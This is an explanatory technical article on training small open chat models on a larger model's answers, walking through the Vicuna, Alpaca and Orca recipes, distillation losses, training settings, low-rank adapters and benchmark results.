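# Fine-tuning small open chat models on outputs of larger models: what the Orca and Vicuna recipes transfer and what they leave behind

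## How one language model is trained on another's answers

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is to follow a given text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models trained further to answer people. In 2023 several research groups built small assistants cheaply by training an open model, one whose weights they could download, on answers written by ChatGPT or a similar system. Vicuna was trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website, and Orca was trained on a larger model's explanations. The stronger model, which supplies the answers, is called the teacher, and the smaller model that trains on them is called the student.

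Researchers disagree about what the student model gains this way. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that models trained on ChatGPT's answers pick up its style but not its factual accuracy. Judging such a claim requires knowing what the training rewards.

### Base models and supervised fine-tuning

The student begins as a base model, which has been through pretraining but has not been trained as an assistant. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the network learns to predict the next token of web pages and other text. Meta's LLaMA models are base models and were a common starting point in 2023. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) lists the smallest with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and a trillion tokens of pretraining text.

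A base model makes a poor assistant because it is trained to continue documents rather than answer requests. On the web, a question may well be followed by more questions from the same exam. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, attributes invented facts and ignored instructions to this mismatch between the training objective and what users want. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi et al., 2022) measured the effect on OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Given only the instructions for 119 kinds of task, the model mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop. It scored 6.8 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. After fine-tuning on about 52,000 instructions, the same model scored 39.9.

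Student models have some of their ability before fine-tuning. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues found in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) that GPT-3 answered about 37.7% of their multiple-choice exam questions correctly with no examples in the prompt, and 43.9% when the prompt began with a few solved examples. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could answer questions about code, but only with more careful prompting. A student that does better after training on a teacher's answers may therefore have gained an ability, or may only need less careful prompting to use one it already had.

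Supervised fine-tuning continues a language model's next-token training on example conversations. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They wrote example answers for the supervised stage, which used about 13,000 prompts, and later ranked the model's outputs for reinforcement learning. The open recipes of 2023 mostly stopped after the supervised stage and used answers from a teacher model instead of contractors.

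Each training example is one long sequence in which markers show where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin, with an end marker after every reply. Wang, Ivison and colleagues give the usual loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $t_j$ is the $j$-th token, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student assigns with its current parameters $\theta$. The mask $m_j$ is 1 for tokens in the assistant's replies and 0 for the user's text, so the student uses the user's text as context but isn't trained to produce it. In a conversation of several turns, the student is trained to predict every reply from all the text before it. It is also trained to predict the end marker, which teaches it to stop.

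Suppose a user asks for the capital of Tanzania and the teacher replies, "The capital is Dodoma." The table shows made-up probabilities for each token of the reply before and after some training, and the resulting losses, calculated with natural logarithms. For simplicity, each word is one token.

| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (user's question) | any | 0 | any | 0 |
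| The | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| capital | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Dodoma | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| (end marker) | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Total | | 5.55 | | 1.10 |

The loss has dropped by four fifths, and roughly two thirds of the drop comes from the phrasing and the end marker, which carry no facts. At the fourth position, the student may still give "Dar", the start of "Dar es Salaam", a probability of 0.50. It would then name the wrong city in the teacher's phrasing. The loss weights all tokens in a reply equally, so a low loss does not prove that the student has learned the facts as well as the phrasing.

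### Text alone or the teacher's probabilities

Gudibande and colleagues use "imitation" to mean collecting a proprietary model's outputs and fine-tuning another model on them. The company's interface returns only text, not the probability of each token. From the reply about Tanzania, a student model gets the word "Dodoma" but not whether the teacher gave it a probability of 0.99 or 0.55.

Distillation is the wider term. It covers any training on a teacher's outputs, including its token probabilities where these are available. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, compared two forms of it in machine translation. In the word-level form, the student's loss at each position is

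$$-\sum_{k} q(k)\,\log p_\theta(k)$$

where $k$ runs over the whole vocabulary and $q(k)$ is the teacher's probability for token $k$. If the teacher gives "Dodoma" 0.90 and "Dar" 0.08, the student has a target for both. In the sequence-level form, the teacher translates all the training sentences and the student then trains on those translations as if they were ordinary data. Imitating ChatGPT amounts to the same procedure with a different teacher. *KD4MT*, a survey of the translation literature, gives the common names for the two: *KD4MT* (2026) calls training on probabilities "soft" distillation and training on text "hard".

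In Kim and Rush's English-to-German experiments, students trained on the teacher's text, the hard form, did better than those trained on its word-level probabilities, and the best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. This is surprising because in German-to-English, the single translation that a simple search picked held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Translation is a narrow task, though, and Gudibande and colleagues distinguish this local imitation from broad imitation of a teacher's whole range of behaviour, which needs far more varied data.

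Text also has the practical advantage that any student can train on it. Matching probabilities token by token is simplest when teacher and student divide text into the same tokens, and Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, took both models from one family for that reason.

### Forward and reverse KL

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is not symmetric, so there are two ways to compare a teacher $q$ with a student $p_\theta$:

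$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_k q(k)\log\frac{q(k)}{p_\theta(k)} \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_k p_\theta(k)\log\frac{p_\theta(k)}{q(k)}$$

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL weights it by the student's. Both are zero when the distributions agree, so the choice between them matters when the student cannot match the teacher exactly, as is usual for a small model.

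A teacher might open its reply with "Dodoma" 49% of the time, "The" 49% of the time and "Dar" 2% of the time. One student gives each opening a third of its probability, while a second gives "Dodoma" 96% and the others 2% each. Forward KL is lower for the first student (0.32 against 1.24) because the second rarely uses "The", which the teacher uses often. Reverse KL is lower for the second student (0.58 against 0.68) because the first puts a third of its probability on "Dar", which the teacher rarely uses. Forward KL is therefore called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) warns that a student trying to cover everything may give weight to tokens that are improbable under the teacher, and so make things up. The drawback of reverse KL is less varied output.

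Fine-tuning on sampled teacher text belongs on the forward side. Write $y$ for a whole reply. For a given prompt, forward KL splits into two averages over replies drawn from the teacher:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log q(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log p_\theta(y)]$$

The first average depends only on the teacher, so changing the student doesn't affect it. In the second, the log-probability of a reply is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the negative of that sum is the masked loss. The expected loss therefore equals the forward KL plus a constant, the teacher's entropy (a measure of how varied its replies are), so a change to the student reduces the loss exactly when it reduces the KL. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives this token by token, and *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) derives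 it for whole replies.

The equivalence holds in expectation, for replies sampled from the teacher without selection. Real datasets usually have one reply per prompt, and if their creators discard some replies, the student moves towards the distribution of the teacher's remaining replies.

During training, the student always continues from the teacher's text, but in use it continues from its own, so an early mistake can lead it into contexts that the training never covered. On-policy distillation is meant to address this by training the student on text it writes itself, with the teacher supplying target probabilities for each token. When Agarwal and colleagues tried it on small models of the T5 family, the gains over the starting student were about twice those from standard distillation (2.1 times in summarisation, 1.7 in translation and 1.9 in arithmetic).

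On-policy training often uses reverse KL, but whether the student or the teacher writes the text is a separate choice from the direction of KL. When Piskorz and colleagues varied the two independently on three reasoning tasks, the best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text, so training on a teacher's text is not an obvious handicap. Forward KL scored between 71% and 73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) found that the direction of KL also affects how many facts the student learns. All of these options require the teacher's probabilities, so they are unavailable to someone who imitates ChatGPT through its interface.

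### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

Self-Instruct and Alpaca were the immediate predecessors of the 2023 chat models. For Self-Instruct, Wang, Kordi and colleagues wrote 175 tasks by hand, prompted GPT-3 with eight instructions at a time to generate new ones, and discarded any that overlapped too much with the existing pool. They ended with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own output, so there was no stronger teacher. One team member checked 200 examples and found only 54% valid in every part. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) simplified the procedure and used a stronger teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model. Generating its 52,000 examples cost less than 500 dollars, and fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours and cost less than 100 dollars. In a blind comparison by five of the team, Alpaca won 90 comparisons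 and its teacher won 89. Alpaca's replies, like those of text-davinci-003, were typically shorter than ChatGPT's. But Alpaca was prone to hallucination (stating falsehoods fluently), even compared with its teacher. In one published example, it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

### The tests

A score of 90 to 89 from five raters does not separate style from substance. Most of the evidence on student models comes from a few standard tests. The usual test of factual knowledge is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam by Hendrycks and colleagues that covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%, and Hendrycks and colleagues put expert accuracy at about 90%. Earlier work found that writing out the reasoning first does not improve MMLU scores, which suggests that the test draws mainly on knowledge, though *What Does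 MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) notes that this diagnosis was only heuristic. Natural Questions is a harder test of recall because it asks for facts about Wikipedia entities without offering options. Gudibande and colleagues score it by exact match with the reference answer.

GSM8K tests arithmetic reasoning with 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each, about 1,000 of which are reserved for the test. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, reports that a fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the problems when it showed its working and 5.2% when it gave only the answer. Showing its working therefore affected the model's accuracy as well as the style of its answers.

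BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) consists of 23 varied reasoning tasks on which no earlier language model had beaten the average human rater. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) counts 6,511 questions in it. Both low and high scores need careful interpretation. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) point out that 13 of the tasks offer five answers or fewer, so a model can get many questions right by guessing, and that leading models had already passed 90%.

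TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts "No comment" as a truthful reply and rates informativeness separately for that reason. A student model can therefore raise its truthfulness score by answering more cautiously, without learning any new facts. MT-Bench tests conversation over several turns, with another language model as the judge. In the version that *SafeTuneBed* (2025) describes, the judge scores each reply from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance and coherence, and a confident wrong answer may appear to have all three.

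A student model may therefore score higher on any of these tests because it has learned the teacher's style, facts, reasoning, or other behaviour such as a readiness to refuse, and the evidence has to show which of these it learned.

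## The Vicuna recipe and its training settings

Vicuna used Alpaca's base model, LLaMA, and much of its training code, but replaced the machine-generated instructions with real users' conversations with ChatGPT. The Vicuna Team (2023) collected about 70,000 of these conversations and used them to train models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They reported that the larger model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as rated by GPT-4.

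Many of the same people soon published a fuller account, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which gives the training settings and describes a larger version of the dataset, with 125,000 conversations.

### From shared conversations to training sequences

The conversations came from ShareGPT, a website where users chose what to post, so the collection probably favours conversations that somebody found useful or impressive. It also contains outputs from more than one teacher model, since Zheng and colleagues were able to pick out a subset of conversations with GPT-4.

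ShareGPT supplied the conversations as HTML, the code of web pages. The team converted them back to markdown, a plain-text notation that marks lists and headings with symbols such as asterisks and hash signs. When ChatGPT had answered with a bulleted list, the student was therefore trained to predict the bullets as ordinary tokens. The team then filtered out some inappropriate or low-quality samples but did not give its criteria.

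Many conversations were longer than the 2,048 tokens the student could process at once, so the team cut them into segments. In the larger dataset, 125,000 conversations became 257,000 sequences containing 370 million tokens, or about 1,440 tokens each. A segment from the middle of a conversation lacks the turns before it. If the user asks for a shorter version of a paragraph in the previous segment, the student has to predict the shortened paragraph without the original. Neither account of Vicuna measures how often this happens or whether it does any harm.

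The loss covers only the chatbot's replies, as in the masked formula above. Zheng and colleagues report an average of 2.9 turns per sequence and 373 tokens per reply. That comes to about 278 million reply tokens, or three quarters of the dataset. Alpaca's 52,000 replies average 65 tokens. Vicuna's dataset therefore has about five times as many sequences as Alpaca's but about 80 times as much reply text, most of it in the long, structured form that ChatGPT showed its users.

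The Vicuna Team did not release the dataset, so other researchers had to assemble their own. Wang, Ivison and colleagues used a public reproduction, split it the same way without further filtering, and ended with 168,864 examples. Gudibande and colleagues started with about 90,000 ShareGPT dialogues and kept about 50,000 after removing duplicate queries and non-English conversations. They also added ChatGPT answers from two other sources. Two models described as "trained on ShareGPT" may therefore have quite different training data.

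### Costs and licence limits

Training the first version took a day on eight Nvidia A100 chips. The Vicuna Team put the cost at about $140 for the 7-billion-parameter model and $300 for the 13-billion-parameter one. The team saved money by using spot instances, which are spare cloud machines that a provider rents at a discount and may reclaim at any moment, with a tool that automatically resumed training after interruptions. It estimated that the two models would have cost about $500 and $1,000 without spot instances. These figures exclude the data, which ShareGPT's users had already produced at no cost to the team.

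The team offered the model's weights for non-commercial use only. For the online demo, they cited LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms of use for its models' output, and ShareGPT's privacy practices. They released the training code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

### The settings side by side

The table compares Vicuna with four other recipes. Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained the Tülu family of models on mixtures of human-written and model-written data. Their appendix gives no batch size, but Pareja, Nayak and colleagues (2024) list it as 128 in *Unveiling the Secret Recipe*. Pareja, Nayak and colleagues also list three epochs, where Wang, Ivison and colleagues give two. The two newer recipes train students on long written solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes six students with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples. *Hybrid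 Policy Distillation for LLMs* (2026) describes students with 1 to 3 billion parameters, trained on 40,000 examples.

| Recipe | Peak learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Maximum length (tokens) | Warm-up and schedule | Updates (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Zheng and colleagues | 2e-5 | 128 | 3 | 2,048 | not reported | 6,000 |
| Gudibande and colleagues | 2e-3, rescaled | 32 | 1 | 2,048 | 1,000 steps of warm-up | 2,300 (largest dataset) |
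| Tülu, 7B and 13B, Wang, Ivison and colleagues | 2e-5 | 128 | 2 | 2,048 | 3% warm-up, linear decay | 2,600 (ShareGPT alone) |
| *DeepSeek-R1* students | 2e-5 to 1e-4 | 64 | 2–3 | 32,768 | cosine decay to a tenth | 25,000–37,500 |
| *Hybrid Policy Distillation for LLMs* | 5e-5 to 1e-4 | 256 | 10 | 10,240 | cosine decay to a tenth | 1,600 |

The notation 2e-5 means 0.00002. For their 30- and 65-billion-parameter models, Wang, Ivison and colleagues halved both the learning rate and the maximum length.

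An update is one adjustment of the student's parameters. The batch size is the number of sequences that contribute to it, and an epoch is one pass through the dataset. The number of updates is therefore the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size. For Vicuna's 125,000 conversations,

$$\frac{125{,}000 \times 3}{128} \approx 2{,}930$$

However, the student trains on sequences rather than whole conversations, and with 257,000 sequences the number of training steps rises to about 6,020. The run processed about 1.1 billion tokens, counting repeats. That is roughly seven times as many as the students of Gudibande and colleagues, who saw at most 150 million tokens in a single pass. The amount of training is one possible reason for any difference in these models' test scores.

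### What each setting does

**Sequence length.** The maximum length determines how much of a conversation the student can process at once. Alpaca's limit was 512 tokens, which would have cut most ShareGPT conversations into fragments. The Vicuna Team raised it to 2,048, which required more memory. To make room, they used gradient checkpointing, which discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed, and FlashAttention, a more memory-efficient way of computing how tokens influence one another. The students in *DeepSeek-R1* needed sixteen times Vicuna's length because their training examples include long written reasoning. None of these recipes includes an experiment that varies only the length.

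**Epochs.** With more epochs, the student practises more on the same replies and eventually starts to memorise them, which causes the loss to rise on validation data (examples held back from training). O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, observed this rise after about two epochs. Beyond that point, the judged quality of the answers did not improve and the students became worse at following general instructions. Adding fresh examples lowered the loss but did not make further epochs worthwhile. The researchers work at Baseten, which sells AI infrastructure, and their data came from four customers' specialised tasks, so a varied chat dataset may tolerate more repetition.

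The right number of epochs may also depend on the source of the text. In *STOP* (2026), a study of shortening written reasoning, 7- and 8-billion-parameter students trained for six epochs on text derived from their own output. With a teacher's text, six epochs caused severe overfitting, so the main comparison used two. Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna for three epochs on the full dataset but five on their "Selected" subset of 3,000 sequences, so a difference between those two models could come from the data or from the number of epochs. Long training may also have a drawback when the replies contain facts that the student does not know.

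**Batch size.** Each update follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters lowers the loss fastest, averaged over the batch. A larger batch gives a less noisy average but fewer updates per epoch. Pareja and colleagues tested this on Granite 7B, an IBM base model, with three batch sizes:

| Batch size | Best MMLU score | Examples processed by then | Best MT-Bench score | Examples processed by then |
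|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 51.6% | 2.1 million | 6.41 | 1.8 million |
| 3,840 | 52.6% | 3.7 million | 6.77 | 4.4 million |
| 7,680 | 52.9% | 8.9 million | 6.83 | 8.6 million |

Pareja and colleagues concluded that the batch size of 128 used by both Tülu and Vicuna is too small. In their experiments, though, small batches learned faster per example and fell behind only after a long run. Vicuna's whole run covered about 770,000 sequences, counting repeats, well short of the point where the small-batch run peaked. With a batch of 3,840, it would have had only about 200 updates. O'Neill and colleagues likewise found that smaller batches reached a lower loss when they fixed training at one epoch. Pareja and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

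**Learning rate.** The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. If it is too low, the student barely changes during a short run, and if it is too high, the student may lose existing abilities or training may fail. Pareja and colleagues raised it from 2e-5 to 1e-4 on Granite 7B and kept the training data and other settings the same. MMLU stayed at 52%, but MT-Bench fell from 6.76 to 6.47 and GSM8K from 38% to 30%. So when two students differ in both data and settings, even an eight-point gap in arithmetic may not come from what the teacher wrote.

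In the same sweep, the runs with the lowest learning rates had the highest training loss and the best final scores, so fitting the training replies more closely did not make a better assistant. The best rate also depends on the base model. Pareja and colleagues preferred 2e-5 for Granite but 1e-6 for Mistral 7B. O'Neill and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found the best rate near 3e-5 when they trained all the weights. Vicuna's 2e-5 is close to that, although neither Vicuna paper reports trying another value.

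**Warm-up and schedule.** During warm-up the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak, and the schedule then sets how it changes. Cosine decay lowers it along a smooth curve, and linear decay lowers it along a straight line. Warm-up guards against badly sized steps at the start. Adam, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates), scales its steps by a running estimate of each gradient's typical size, which can be out of date while the model is changing fast. *Adafactor* (2018) reports that removing warm-up from a translation model trained from scratch lowered its translation score from 25.4 to 23.1, and to 0.1 in a variant without momentum (the averaging of gradients over successive steps).

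Warm-up seems to matter less in fine-tuning, which starts from a model that already works. Pareja and colleagues got results at least as good without it, and found little difference between a constant learning rate and cosine decay. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) reports a similar result for warm-up, but the schedule changed accuracy by about 5% when training low-rank adapters. The peak learning rate may explain the disagreement. O'Neill and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on an 8-billion-parameter model and found a constant rate slightly better than cosine decay at 1e-4, about equal at 3e-4 and clearly worse at 1e-3. At 3e-3, the constant-rate runs became unstable.

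Warm-up may have confounded Gudibande and colleagues' comparison of small and large datasets. Their 1,000 warm-up steps cover 32,000 blocks of text, or at most 66 million tokens, and their datasets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. If they used the same warm-up throughout, the smallest runs ended long before the learning rate reached its peak, and even the largest spent about two fifths of its updates getting there. The models trained on less data would then also have been trained at lower learning rates.

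### Why 2e-3 and 2e-5 are not comparable

The learning rate of Gudibande and colleagues looks a hundred times higher than Vicuna's. The numbers have different units, however. In simplified form, Adam changes a weight $w$ as follows:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient and $\hat v$ is a running average of the gradient's square. The fraction's magnitude is usually at most about 1, so a weight moves by at most roughly $\eta$ in one update. At a learning rate of 2e-5, weights of 0.01 and 1 both move by up to about 0.00002.

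Gudibande and colleagues used AdamW, a common version of Adam, "with gradients re-scaled by the magnitude of each weight". Taken literally, this would do almost nothing. As *Zipformer* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, points out, Adam is unaffected by the scale of the gradients: multiplying them all by ten multiplies $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ by ten as well, and the fraction stays the same. The phrase presumably refers to a known variant that rescales the update instead:

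$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, s\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}$$

The factor $s$ is the typical size of the weights, for which *Adafactor* uses the root mean square of the whole matrix. The learning rate is now a proportion: 2e-3 means that weights change by up to about 0.2% of their typical size per update. In a matrix whose weights are typically 0.01 in size, that comes to

$$0.002 \times 0.01 = 0.00002$$

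which is the same step that Vicuna's 2e-5 allows. In a matrix with weights around 0.05 the step would be five times Vicuna's, and for the few parameters close to 1 it would be a hundred times larger. *Zipformer* uses larger learning rates with this kind of scaling for the same reason, since typical weights are far smaller than 1.

*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) found that adding the rescaling to Adam slightly lowered the loss in most of the configurations tested. Neither Gudibande and colleagues nor Vicuna's developers report a run with the other group's optimiser settings, so their results don't show how much the choice affected what their student models learned. The apparent hundredfold difference is not evidence that one group trained a hundred times more aggressively.

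### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

The 2023 recipes in the table use full fine-tuning, in which every weight of the student can change. This takes a lot of memory because the computer has to store four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, its gradient and Adam's two running averages. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that is 28 billion numbers, not counting the text being processed.

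Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the requirement by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the student uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, is small, and $\alpha$ is a fixed multiplier. Training usually starts with $B$ set to zero, so the student at first behaves exactly like the base model. Only $A$ and $B$ change, and only they need gradients and running averages. After training, the product can be added to $W$, and the finished model is no larger or slower than before.

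A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter has $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 8 = 65{,}536$, or 0.4% as many, and a rank-64 adapter has about 524,000, or 3%. However, an adapter's change to $W$ can combine only $r$ independent directions, whereas full fine-tuning could use all 4,096. A low rank might be a bottleneck if a student needs many unrelated changes, such as thousands of new facts.

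O'Neill and colleagues trained the same models on the same data with full fine-tuning and with low-rank adapters. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower validation loss in all 72 comparisons, but the median adapter achieved 98% of its improvement over the base model while training between 3% and 13% as many parameters. Raising the adapter rank helped only up to about 64. Each training set had only 5,000 examples, all from a single specialised task, and the runs lasted one epoch. A dataset like ShareGPT covers far more subjects and may need more capacity, so the 98% figure would need to be tested on a Vicuna-style student.

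LoRA also needs its own learning rate. In the same experiments, the best value was about 1e-3 for every model size, some 33 times the best value for full fine-tuning. Published recipes often use lower rates. *STOP* uses 1e-4 with a rank of 8 and an $\alpha$ of 32. So does *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which trained students on the output of GPT-4o mini to detect false statements. These rates require the same care as the rescaled 2e-3. With a rank of 8 and an $\alpha$ of 32, the formula multiplies the adapter's output by 4. O'Neill and colleagues used a rank of 64 with the same $\alpha$, which multiplies it by 0.5. A lower learning rate can therefore still change the student's behaviour as fast.

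Advice on batch size also differs. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size while training adapters for Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on mathematics problems. Accuracy reached about 20% with batches of up to 128 and declined from 256 upwards. Pareja and colleagues, who recommend batches in the thousands, did not test LoRA. The two studies also differ in model size, data and length of training, so it is unclear whether the adapters explain the different advice.

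## The Orca recipe: training on a larger model's explanations

A student model can fit its teacher's replies closely while being shown little of how the teacher reached them. Microsoft Research trained its two 2023 Orca models with the usual masked loss, but asked the teacher to explain its answers. *Orca 2* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2023) describes both the second model and its predecessor, Orca 1.

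### Explanation tuning

A system message is a general instruction given to a chat model before the user's request. For Orca 1, the researchers wrote a set of these by hand, such as "think step-by-step", and combined them with prompts from many different tasks. ChatGPT or GPT-4 answered as the teacher, and the student model learned to predict the answer from the system message and the prompt. One prompt can yield several training examples, because the teacher answers differently under different system messages.

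Mitra and colleagues call this explanation tuning. They offer it as a remedy for the problem Gudibande and colleagues described, in which student models write in the right style but get the answer wrong. In their view, very short answers leave out the reasoning the student would need for other tasks.

One of their examples asks for the correct order of five shuffled sentences, here in paraphrase:

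1. He was afraid until he learned that she was fine.
2. He often saw terrible crashes, which upset him.
3. One day he went to the scene of a crash.
4. Bruce was a traffic policeman.
5. He recognised the car of his friend Tanya.

The right answer is 42351. With no special instruction, GPT-4 replied only "43152", an order in which Bruce fears for Tanya before he recognises her car. The researchers then gave it a system message with five steps: find the theme, look for causes and effects, pick the opening sentence, arrange the rest, and state the order. GPT-4 wrote about 140 words, listed the sentences in the right order and ended with 42351.

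Some requests for an explanation failed. A plain step-by-step prompt produced the wrong answer, 43521. With another prompt, GPT-4 first gave the wrong digits and then explained the correct order.

LLaMA's tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, so with the bare answer the student has only five digits and an end marker to predict. The student has to choose the first digit directly from the shuffled sentences. In the explained version, the explanation puts the sentences in order before the digits appear, so the student only has to match each sentence to its number. But the digits make up a tiny share of the loss, so, as in the Tanzania example, the student could lower the loss considerably by learning only the style.

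### Data and training settings

Orca 1 is a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4. The prompts come from four parts of FLAN, a large collection of existing language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions. Those four parts have 1,913 tasks in total. Vicuna's prompts come instead from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share.

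Orca 2 starts from LLaMA-2, the next generation of Meta's base models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Its training has three stages:

| Data | Epochs | Time for the 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN with its original answers | 1 | 17 hours |
| 5 million ChatGPT answers from Orca 1 | 3 | 40 hours |
| 1 million GPT-4 answers from Orca 1 and 817,000 new examples | 4 | 23 hours |

The 13B run used 32 A100 chips for about 80 hours, about 13 times the computing time of the first Vicuna. In the second and third stages alone, the student processed about 22 million examples, counting repeats, compared with Vicuna's 770,000 sequences. But many of Orca's examples are short, and Orca 2's developers packed several into each sequence of up to 4,096 tokens.

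Mitra and colleagues took the staged order, which they call progressive learning, from Orca 1. They do not compare it with any other order, so their results don't show whether training on ChatGPT's answers before GPT-4's helps. They also give no learning rate or batch size for Orca 2, and no training settings for Orca 1 beyond its data and base model. Much the same group gives fuller settings for a later model, Orca-3, in *AgentInstruct* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2024). They used a peak learning rate of 8e-6, less than half of Vicuna's, with 500 warm-up steps, cosine decay and three epochs. They trained on 152 chips with a batch size of 10 on each, which suggests 1,520 sequences per update.

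### Orca 2 and the erased instruction

Orca 2 is based on the idea that the best way to solve a problem depends on both the task and the model. GPT-4 may be able to directly answer a question that a small model needs to work through in steps. The researchers therefore sorted 1,448 FLAN tasks into 126 sub-categories, chose a strategy for each, guided by Orca 1's performance, and wrote detailed system messages to make the teacher follow it.

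Before training the student, they replaced every detailed message with the same generic one, which tells the model to be a cautious and helpful assistant. They call this prompt erasing. Write $x$ for the user's prompt, $y$ for the teacher's answer, $s$ for the detailed message and $s_0$ for the generic one. The two students then learn different probabilities:

$$\text{Orca 1: } p_\theta(y \mid s, x) \qquad\qquad \text{Orca 2: } p_\theta(y \mid s_0, x)$$

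In both cases the teacher generated $y$ given $s$. For the story about Bruce, Orca 2's training example contains the shuffled sentences and the worked answer but not the five steps that produced it. To predict how the answer begins, the student must infer the strategy from the task.

Of the 817,000 new examples, about 602,000 use FLAN prompts and 160,000 are mathematics problems. Another 55,000 include solved examples in the prompt, and 2,000 are summaries of synthetic conversations between doctors and patients.

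If the student reliably chose the best strategy, it should score about the same with an empty system message as with the generic "cautious" one. The 13B model's scores often differ greatly between the two. The cautious message raises accuracy from 58% to 71% on DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, but lowers it from 93% to 85% on the easier half of ARC, a school science exam. On one logic task in BBH, it raises accuracy from 11% to 51%. That task has two possible answers, so the 11% score is probably due partly to poor reasoning and partly to replies that the scoring program could not read. Mitra and colleagues list sensitivity to the system message among the model's limitations. They don't report results for a student trained without prompt erasing, so the contribution of prompt erasing itself is unknown.

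### Results

The table compares the Orca models with the teachers and with two other assistants built on LLaMA-2. LLaMA-2-Chat is Meta's assistant, and WizardLM is a student trained on complex machine-written instructions. The prompts contained no solved examples. The BBH figures for Orca 1, LLaMA-2-Chat and WizardLM are averages of their published task scores.

| Model | BBH | MMLU | GSM8K | MT-Bench | Hallucination rate |
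|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca 1, 13B | 47.8% | 53.8% | 26.5% | 5.92 | 22.7% |
| Orca 2, 13B | 50.2% | 57.7% | 59.1% | 6.15 | 11.0% |
| Orca 2, 13B, cautious message | 50.0% | 59.3% | 65.7% | 5.72 | 29.0% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, 13B | 33.9% | 49.1% | 25.1% | 6.64 | 47.5% |
| WizardLM, 13B | 38.5% | 42.8% | 48.6% | 6.36 | 28.7% |
| ChatGPT | 55.4% | 68.9% | 79.4% | 8.01 | 6.4% |
| GPT-4 | 69.0% | 80.6% | 85.5% | 9.04 | 2.8% |

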